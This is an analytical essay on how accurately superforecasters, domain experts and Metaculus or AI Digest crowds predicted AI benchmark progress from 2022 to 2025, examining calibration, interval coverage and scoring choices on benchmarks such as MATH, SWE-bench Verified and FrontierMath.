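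The organisers awarded prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. On questions about the distant future, where waiting for the outcome was impractical, they paid people for predicting what other participants would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. The benchmark questions didn't need it, since the first of them was about 2024.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Participants gave some practical reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by then. Another found written threads a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Many people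 also dropped out, and one commenter put the rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

Hadshar reports answers from only five to nine AI experts, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters, on two questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusual answers could noticeably change the experts' group forecast. The experts had also volunteered to spend months debating existential risk, so they may not represent AI researchers in general.

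### Forecasts made around the time of Minerva

The tournament included questions on the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had already achieved.

The timing explains some of this. Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, and the median date of the first-stage forecasts was in July. Some superforecasters had probably answered before the paper came out, or hadn't yet heard of it. Steinhardt suggested that others may have run out of time to revise their forecasts, and that the AI experts, whose first forecasts were much higher, may have learned of the result sooner.

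How the 55% figure reflects on the superforecasters' judgment depends on what they knew. For someone who thought the record was still 6.9%, it left room for a very large improvement in two years, and was well above the Hypermind crowd's 2021 median of about 31% for June 2024. But anyone who gave that figure knowing about Minerva was treating a stall in progress as almost certain. Steinhardt took the figure as a sign of poor intuitions about AI, which is fair to the extent that the superforecasters had failed to foresee Minerva, though almost everyone else had too.

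By the final stage, with a median date in October, the superforecasters had raised their 95th percentile by more than 33 points from the first stage. Its new value can be estimated from a comparison Steinhardt made in August 2023, when the Metaculus median forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 88.9%. The Metaculus crowd gave about a 25% chance to a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and about a 15% chance to a score above the experts' 95th percentile, which was 95%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile must therefore have been between 88.9% and 95%. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's report on the 2021 forecasts as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters changed this forecast much more in response to a single published result than they changed their forecasts on the large questions in response to four months of argument.

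The experts' final median for MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was higher than theirs, at 97.5%. He attributed the difference to practice, because people new to forecasting tend to make their 95% ranges too narrow.

### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published its scores. Besides MATH and MMLU, the resolved questions covered QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts with multiple-choice questions, and the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for the outcomes that occurred:

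| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

The experts' 21.4% probability for MATH at first seems too high. Their 95th percentile was 95%, and the record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's Metaculus question. These figures imply that the experts gave a score that high only slightly more than a 5% chance. The institute's summary doesn't give the score it used or explain how it calculated the probabilities, but the other figures narrow down the explanation.

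The institute most likely used a score lower than 94.8%. If 21.4% is the probability that the experts gave to a result at least as high as the real one, the real result was at the 78.6th percentile of their forecast. A bell curve fitted to their median of 80% and their 95th percentile of 95% puts that percentile at a score of about 87%, and a straight line between the two points puts it at about 89.5%. The 9.3% that the institute reports for the superforecasters also fits a score in this region. A result of 94.8% would probably have been above their 95th percentile, so the matching figure would have been below 5%.

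A record in the high 80s would make sense if the question was about the middle of 2024, not the end. Steinhardt compared the tournament's 2024 forecasts with the Metaculus forecasts for June 2024, which suggests that the dates were the same.

Two other explanations are possible. The institute may have averaged the experts' individual probabilities, in which case a few optimists could raise the figure. But they would have to be extreme, because if four experts in five gave a 5% chance to a score of 94.8% or more, the fifth would have to give it 87% to bring the average to 21.4%. Or the institute may have used the probability of some range of scores around the result, in which case the figures would not show how far up the distribution the result fell.

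If the first explanation is right, the table can be used to check coverage. The central 90% intervals contained the result in all six group forecasts for the three benchmarks. The central 80% intervals contained it in four, and the superforecasters' intervals for MATH and MMLU missed. This is good coverage for so small a sample, but the result was above the median in all six forecasts. If the institute had scored MATH against 94.8%, the experts' 90% interval would have contained the result by only 0.2 points, and the superforecasters' would probably have missed.

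For the three benchmarks together, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine tail probabilities, gives about a 4% chance that a calibrated group would see results as far above its forecasts as the superforecasters did. For the experts the chance is about 28%, which is no evidence that they were miscalibrated. Both calculations treat the benchmarks as independent, but all three depend on progress in language models, which weakens the case against the superforecasters.

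If 43.5% is a tail probability, the QuALITY result was just above the experts' median, though the institute lists it among the scores that were significantly higher than anticipated. Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress on this benchmark. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) asked for the record on QuALITY's harder questions by January 2025. The forecasters' median was 80.6 and the middle half of their distribution ran from 71.4 to 89.3, but the question resolved at 69.7. As with MATH in early 2022, the published record may have lagged behind what AI systems could do.

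### Gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad forecast was the worst of the four. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, so the date fell before their central 90% interval. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance, so the date fell inside their 90% interval but outside their 80% interval.

The Olympiad question asked for a date, however, and could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI won gold by then, so an early tally makes forecasts of this kind look worse than they are. Excluding it raises the average probability from 24.6% to 30% for the experts and from 9.7% to 12.2% for the superforecasters. If these are tail probabilities, calibrated forecasts would average about 50% over many questions, so the exclusion reduces the apparent bias but does not remove it.

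The forecasts may have been low partly because participants expected too little spending on AI. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the figure would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who checked the tournament's report, the experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. If the higher estimates were closer to the truth, discussion made the experts' forecasts worse on this question.

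### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

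The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast technological change in general. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did on two climate questions, but progress was slow and their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

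The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast was slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

That result is less damning given the questions asked, and it doesn't carry over easily to AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both. On MATH, assuming no change from 50.3% would have been a poor forecast for 2024. Extending Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month to June 2024 would have been no better, because that gives 120% when the maximum score is 100%.

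## Do crowds underestimate benchmarks across many questions?

Most of the evidence of underestimation so far comes from two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. A larger sample comes from a Metaculus tournament commissioned in 2019 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators, with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years.

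Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, including $6,500 for essays. Forecasting ran in three rounds between December 2020 and April 2021. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, forecasters had to answer every question in a round to qualify for a prize, and questions resolving after about mid-February 2022 did not count towards the prizes. The prizes therefore rewarded broad participation but gave forecasters no financial reason to work hard on the longer-range questions.

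By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously, each with 26 to 100 forecasters. The resolved benchmark questions were mostly about older tests, such as recognising objects in photographs, labelling every pixel of a street scene and predicting the next word of a text, and none were about MATH or MMLU.

### How Prieto tested for bias

Javier Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed those 69 questions for Open Philanthropy. For each question, he found the percentile at which the result fell in the "Metaculus prediction", the site's weighted combination of everyone's forecasts, as it stood when the question closed. Questions closed between four months and two years before the date being forecast.

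On some questions a lower number means faster progress, so he reversed the percentiles for those. A high percentile then always means that progress was faster than the crowd expected. For example, the One Billion Word benchmark measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. Its January 2022 result was at the 8th percentile of the forecast, which became the 92nd after the reversal.

Prieto tested whether the percentiles were evenly spread, as they should be for a calibrated crowd. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of results at or below any given percentile and the share expected from an even spread. With 69 questions, that gap has to be about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. It was about 13, so the test did not detect bias in the pooled results.

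The picture changed when he separated the four kinds of question. The table uses the percentiles he published for each one.

| Kind of question | Number | Mean percentile | 95% confidence interval for the mean | Results inside the central 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 | 21 (66%) |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 | 8 (80%) |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 | 7 (70%) |
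| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 | 11 (65%) |
| All | 69 | 44 | 36 to 51 | 47 (68%) |

The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in hardware and papers, and these errors largely cancelled in the pooled results. Economic forecasts were also somewhat too high, but the error was not statistically significant.

Prieto mentions that this pattern could mean AI was improving faster than expected on tests while its wider effects lagged behind, but doubts that some of the other indicators have much to do with AI. Several hardware questions were about a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The worst hardware misses were on how much graphics chip performance a dollar would buy. The median forecast for January 2022 was about three times the actual figure, and Prieto attributes the miss to a price spike caused by supply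 problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The crowd also seems to have assumed that the number of papers would keep growing exponentially. It expected about 9,600 new papers on language processing over one year, and about 8,100 appeared. These forecasting errors are not evidence that the crowd expected too much of AI systems.

### How solid is the benchmark result?

The confidence interval for benchmarks only just excludes 50, and it was calculated as if the 32 questions were independent. They were not, because they covered only 13 benchmarks or indices, most of them at two or three dates. If each of the 13 counts once, the mean percentile is almost unchanged at 62, but its 95% confidence interval widens to between 45 and 79, so the bias is no longer statistically significant.

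Another problem pushes the other way. Three results are at the 0th percentile. Two are for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, and one is for WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. On all three, the record did not change, and the result seems to have been at or near the lowest value the question allowed. A result at that minimum has a percentile of zero even if the forecast put a lot of probability there, so these zeros don't necessarily mean that the crowd had practically ruled the results out. Without these three results, the mean over the remaining 12 benchmarks is 69, with a confidence interval of 57 to 81. The evidence for a bias is therefore fairly good, but weaker than 32 separate questions would suggest.

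Prieto himself was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then. That seems about right.

### Small errors, very narrow ranges

The misses were unlike the one on MATH. For June 2021, the forecast for COCO, an object-detection benchmark, had a median of 57.4 and a middle half from 57.3 to 57.6. The result was 58.7. The error was only 1.3 points, but the forecast was so narrow that the result fell at its 97th percentile. The crowd had expected almost no change from the existing record, and a paper that beat that record came out about a month after the question closed. Prieto looked at the benchmark's history and saw nothing unusual about the jump.

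He suspected something similar on other image benchmarks. As weeks passed without a new record, forecasters moved towards the current score, and then an ordinary improvement arrived after the question closed. On an index of image-classification scores, the crowd's early forecast was close to the final result, but the crowd lowered it before the question closed. Those forecasters overreacted to a few quiet months. Researchers tend to publish around big conferences, so such gaps are weak evidence that progress has stopped.

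The benchmark results are consistent with forecasters relying too much on the current record, which would bias them most on short-range questions, where predicting no change feels safest.

| Date of the result | Benchmark questions | Mean percentile | Results above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 77 | 4 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 65 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 11 | 47 | 1 |

Some of the decline is an artefact, because two of the three results at the 0th percentile are in the last row, whose mean would be 58 without them. At least five of the February 2023 questions also excluded models trained on extra data, which made high scores harder to reach. Still, these results don't suggest that the crowd underestimated benchmarks more when forecasting further ahead.

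Coverage was low at every level that can be checked. The central 50% intervals contained the result on 10 of the 32 benchmark questions, and on 15 the result was better than the top of the interval. The central 80% intervals contained the result on 21. Of the 11 misses, three were at the 0th percentile and the other eight were on the side of faster progress.

The intervals for the other kinds of question were often too narrow as well. In Prieto's published percentiles, 38 results were below the median, and 14 of those were under the 10th percentile, compared with about eight for a calibrated crowd. Prieto wrote that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th, but 24 of the 38 were between them. Over all 69 questions, 80% intervals contained 68% of the results. The test for an even spread did not detect this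 because it is not very sensitive to a modest excess of results at the two ends.

Some of the narrowness may come from Metaculus's software rather than the forecasters. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises", making the combined forecast more confident than the forecasters were. This can help when each person knows something the others don't. But in the discussion of a separate analysis by Metaculus, one of its authors wrote that the simple crowd forecast had been overconfident on the worst numerical AI questions, and that extremising made this worse. Prieto scored only the extremised version, so coverage was probably somewhat better for the crowd's own ranges.

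### Were the forecasts better than guessing?

Prieto also calculated log scores. Metaculus reverses the usual sign, so higher is better, and a flat distribution over a question's allowed range scores zero. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 1 means the forecast gave the actual result twice the probability density that the flat distribution did.

The tournament forecasts had a mean log score of 0.701, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 1.6 times the density of a flat forecast. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the density. About 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than a flat forecast, and Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance.

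Peter Mühlbacher, who worked at Metaculus, objected to both comparisons in the discussion of Prieto's post. He argued that the 70% figure sounds worse than it is, because even a perfect forecast can lose to a flat one quite often. For example, a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives less probability to totals of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 than a flat forecast does, and these totals come up a third of the time. He also thought it was unfair to compare the AI questions with the rest of the site, because many of them closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto accepted that this would be an important caveat.

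The objections are reasonable, but the benchmark forecasts were weaker than their average score suggests. Their mean log score was 0.79, slightly above the tournament's average, but four questions accounted for 95% of the total. On those four, the forecast put a lot of probability at or close to the existing record, which then didn't change. The other 28 benchmark forecasts averaged 0.04, practically the same as a flat distribution would score.

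Longer-range forecasts did not score detectably worse. Prieto fitted a line relating the log score to the number of days between a question's closing and its resolution, and the slope's 95% confidence interval was −0.002 to 0.002 per day. That interval is too wide to rule out a large loss of accuracy at longer ranges, since a slope of −0.002 would lower the score by 0.73 over a year, which is more than the average score.

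### Other audits of Metaculus's AI questions

Prieto's result roughly reversed that of a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which had found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The 2021 analysis used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

Most of that evidence came from yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. A calibrated crowd would see a shortfall that large only about 2.5% of the time if the questions were independent, which they probably were not.

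The 16 numerical questions in the same analysis showed no bias, with eight results above the forecasts and eight below. But coverage was very poor, with only two of the 16 results falling in the middle half of the forecast. The two audits differ on bias, perhaps because they mostly covered different kinds of question, but in both the numerical ranges were too narrow.

A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts did better on a smaller set of the site's questions from late 2019 and early 2020. According to Prieto, their mean log score on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved was 1.766, and he found no evidence of bias. Eleven questions are too few to tell whether these forecasters were better or the questions were easier.

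The harshest criticism came in March 2023 from *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023), which used Brier scores to assess the crowd's forecasts. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on those in Metaculus' artificial intelligence category, which Grilo called close to random.

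Metaculus replied that this category made up only a small part of its AI questions. On a wider set of 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd scored 0.207. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, it scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were uncertain. This is a fair defence against the charge that the crowd was guessing, but it doesn't show that the crowd was well calibrated.

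The part of the reply more relevant to forecast intervals covers 88 numerical questions, which Metaculus scored with the continuous ranked probability score. This score in effect turns a forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and averages the Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for a flat distribution. Forecasts can easily beat a flat distribution and still have tails that are too thin, because this score penalizes overconfidence much less than the log score does.

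### Since 2023

Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or soon after GPT-4 came out, so they mainly test how well people forecast an earlier period of AI. Prieto expected that forecasters had already started to correct for the bias, as he had. In August 2023, Metaculus opened a question on whether its crowd would keep underestimating benchmarks. However, nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the benchmark questions that resolved from 2024 to 2026.

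On individual questions from those years, Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and overestimated it on QuALITY. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) concerned the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. The median forecast was July 2026 and the middle half of forecasts ran from June 2025 to March 2028, but the question resolved in December 2024. Only four people had forecast it, so it is very weak evidence about crowds.

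## How did one-year forecasts for the end of 2025 do?

Forecasts made around the start of 2025 were much closer. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, surveyed people on the best scores that AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. The median forecasts were almost exact on two of the five, and about 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. That is very good coverage, but it rests on only five results.

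### Who answered the survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* arose from a late-2024 debate about whether AI progress was hitting a wall. It had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through their mailing list and among their contacts. Jonas_, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers there to take part and to share the survey with public intellectuals who write about AI. High scorers could appear on a leaderboard.

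The respondents were therefore mostly people who already followed AI closely. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents thought that AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% thought so by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

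The survey offers little evidence that respondents' optimism about AI's abilities made their benchmark forecasts more accurate, even though earlier crowds had mostly expected too little progress. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against 0.059 for those who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were AI enthusiasts, so the comparison doesn't show how the superforecasters of 2022 would have done on the same questions.

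### The five benchmarks

AI Digest chose benchmarks that bear on how soon AI could do AI research itself. A statistical model also forecast three of them.

- RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users reported in real Python projects. The system edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is gone.
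- Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. The fastest human teams needed between two minutes and 25 hours to solve them.
- OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, such as duplicating slides in a presentation. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks.
- FrontierMath has several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days, with answers that a computer can check.

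Epoch AI gives the following medians and results.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

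These questions were hard. On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 40 points on average, compared with 10 for the median forecasts. Respondents also expected a large gain on RE-Bench, with AI going from slightly below the typical expert to nearly the best in a year. When METR gave skilled engineers eight hours on the tasks, the median engineer scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22.

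Four of the five results were above the median forecasts, but two of those were so close that the direction means very little.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Epoch AI found that many expected AI companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores, because a model that does well on hacking tasks might also be good at real attacks, which would bring the company more scrutiny. Others stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate the trend.

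Concern about dangerous abilities turned out to be a reason to publish, though the argument about secrecy was reasonable. The winning score comes from Anthropic's report on the capabilities and safety testing of its model Claude Opus 4.5. The company ran Cybench as part of its checks for dangerous cyber capabilities.

Respondents also started from an outdated record. The survey gave it as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and his co-organisers didn't know about that result while the survey was running. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. This correction is rough, because not everyone forecasts by adding a gain to the current record, but it suggests that a good part of the largest miss came from the question's background material.

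### Why the SWE-bench forecast was too high

Respondents gave several reasons to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified. They thought coding problems suited reasoning models, and they knew companies worked hard to raise their scores on this benchmark in particular. Some also pointed out that scores tend to rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved, and forecast scores close to 90%, where they expected progress to level off.

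Some of these respondents used 72% as the starting point for their forecasts, the score OpenAI reported for its new model o3 in December 2024. The organisers did not accept that score, because o3 had made five attempts at each problem and got credit for the best one. Under the survey's rules, which allow only one attempt per problem, the record that month was 62%.

Epoch AI's analyst thought the arguments were broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that the result was not closer to 90%. Faulty problems did not seem to explain the gap, since earlier reviews had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. The models Epoch AI had tested had also solved different problems, and together they had solved 87% of them.

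A later audit makes faulty problems a better explanation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem description.

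That share of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem but these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the actual result. A model can score higher if it saw the original solutions during training, because it can then pass unfair tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and that all the leading models it tested could recite parts of some problems or their solutions. By June 2026 the record was 88.6%, according to the tracking site gentic.news, so AI reached the forecasters' median within about half a year of the deadline.

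Other forecasters made the same error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reviews a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the group published in April 2025. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by the middle of that year, but the actual best was 74.5%. Both groups expected scores to keep climbing to nearly 90%. It would have been hard to know in 2024 that progress would slow near 80%, but a forecaster could have allowed for the possibility by extending the range downward.

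### Coverage of the 80% intervals

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. Epoch AI published the share of valid intervals that contained the result, and the number can be calculated from that share.

| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Containing the result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 129 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 127 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 91 | 70.0% |
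| OSWorld | 127 | 109 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 101 | 76.5% |
| All five | 684 | 557 | 81.4% |

The 684 forecasts were not independent, because they covered only five outcomes. Everyone who forecast Cybench was scored against the same result, 82%, so a higher or lower result would have turned many hits into misses at once, or the reverse. If the forecasts had been independent, chance would have moved the overall rate by only about three points either way, and 81.4% would have been strong evidence of good calibration. A rough calculation that instead treats each benchmark as a single observation, and the five as a random sample of such questions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 91%.

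The five results may amount to fewer than five independent tests, because Claude Opus 4.5 set the records on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and all five depend on how fast AI improved in a single year. The survey is good evidence that the respondents' ranges were not badly too narrow for 2025. But it doesn't show whether the ranges were exactly right, or were somewhat too narrow and 2025 happened to be a fairly predictable year.

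The table gives coverage for individuals' intervals. The organisers did not combine these into a group interval, and their aggregate forecast was the median of respondents' medians. A pool of the respondents' distributions would be wider than a typical individual's, and its 80% interval would probably have contained all five results. Even on Cybench, where 70% of respondents' own ranges contained the result, it could have fallen above the pool's interval only if those respondents had placed it, on average, at about their 86th percentile or higher.

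Coverage was much worse on a question about revenue, where only 57.7% of 111 intervals contained the result. Respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue multiplied by 12). Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

Here, too, the starting figure was out of date. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast that was far too low, at $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, with a median forecast of 2% and a result of 0.625%, and 73.0% of their intervals contained the result. Over all seven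 questions, the intervals contained the result 77.5% of the time.

The revenue ranges were too narrow to cover such a large error, so the respondents were not giving very wide ranges for everything. On the benchmarks, most medians were close enough to the actual results that moderate ranges could include them, much as the vision medians had been in Steinhardt's contest.

### Who gave an interval, and how wide?

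On each benchmark, fewer than two in five forecasters gave a valid interval. On OSWorld, for example, 127 of 352 did. People who state a range have probably thought harder about their uncertainty than people who give a single number, so the 81.4% may not apply to all the forecasters.

Some of the forecasts were careless. The survey's background notes gave an estimated practical maximum score for each of RE-Bench's seven tasks. Those estimates average 1.82, yet some respondents forecast higher scores. Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit. Several people with forecasts below 0.9 offered little explanation, and one called their answer a naive guess. If such respondents mostly skipped the intervals, the coverage table makes the survey's forecasts look better than they were.

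Epoch AI's table also omits interval widths, so an interval score can't be calculated from it. The total is an average over respondents, and a mix of overconfident and overcautious respondents can produce coverage near 80% even if few are well calibrated.

### The announcement of o3

OpenAI announced o3 around 20 December 2024, while the survey was open. The model's reported score on FrontierMath was about 24%, and no earlier model had scored more than 2%. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project's invitation to a new edition of the survey, reports that 138 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The later group generally expected more progress.

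The two groups made very different forecasts for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI writes that the median forecast before o3 was "around 30% below the resolution value" and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The 30 must be in percentage points, which puts the earlier median at about 11%, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already exceeded that median. If the 30 were a percentage of the result, the median would have been 28.5%, which is above o3's score. If the 10 is also in percentage points, the later median was about 51%.

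The overall median of 40% fell between these two figures. It was so close to the result partly because of how many people happened to answer in each period. If the survey had closed a day before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been about 30 points too low, an error nearly as large as the one on MATH in June 2022. Again the cause was a single advance on a new, very hard benchmark where scores had been close to zero.

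Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third on the leaderboard, also failed to anticipate o3's jump on FrontierMath. She registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a review of them on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she overestimated progress on nearly every other benchmark.

The 76.5% coverage on FrontierMath is an average over both groups. If a third of the 132 intervals came from before the announcement, in line with the leaderboard numbers, and half of those contained the result, the later intervals would have had 90% coverage. The true split may be different, but the earlier group's coverage was almost certainly worse, because people with medians near 11% needed very long upper tails to include 40.7%.

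Forecasters who knew about o3 tended to give it too much weight. A group on Metaculus answered the same questions in early 2025, in a project also called *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. The 15 people who forecast FrontierMath gave a combined estimate of 65.7%, 25 points too high. The group's forecasts for the other four benchmarks, each made by eight to 12 people, were also higher than the AI Digest medians. They were more accurate than those medians on Cybench and OSWorld, but less accurate on RE-Bench and slightly less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

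Epoch AI's analyst had made a similar mistake. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do both would score around 75%. He later thought that these levels did not match what is hard for AI, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument, and that he had read too much into o3. These forecasters gave too much weight to one dramatic month and raised their forecasts too far, much as the Metaculus crowd of 2021 had given too much weight to a few quiet months and lowered its forecasts.

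### Which scores counted

Lifland settled the questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. He had to make some difficult decisions because three of the five benchmarks measured something slightly different by the end of the year.

On RE-Bench, the forecast question was about the best score on all seven original tasks, but the 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Its score for all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. No one had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on the benchmark either, and one of them might have done better. The median forecast of 1.1 was still good, but the apparent error of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the result.

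On FrontierMath, the starting and final scores came from different organisations. OpenAI measured about 24% for o3 in its own test, but the model's best score in Epoch AI's tests was closer to 18.7%. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's creation and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. If OpenAI's scores had been higher by the same margin at the end of 2025, it would have reported 46%, or 52% if the gap had grown in proportion to the score. On OpenAI's scale, the median forecast of about 51% from people who had seen o3's score looks good, and the survey's overall median looks too low.

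OSWorld changed the most. In July 2025 its creators replaced the tasks with a revised version called OSWorld-Verified, though many people still call it OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixes for about 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions, graders that rejected valid solutions and websites that had since changed. The best system on the revised tasks already scored 60.76%, just above the survey's median forecast for December.

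It is hard to know whether the revision made the benchmark easier. One trader compared two systems on both versions in the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction-site question that used the survey's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from at most 28% on the old tasks to about 36% on the new ones, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Lifland wrote in the same comments that the question should resolve on the original version, as best he could estimate, but few people were still running it.

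The creators have kept editing the tasks. In a review of the benchmark, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since July, and that about another 10% depended on live websites. A December 2025 score is therefore not strictly comparable with the 24.5% that respondents saw a year earlier.

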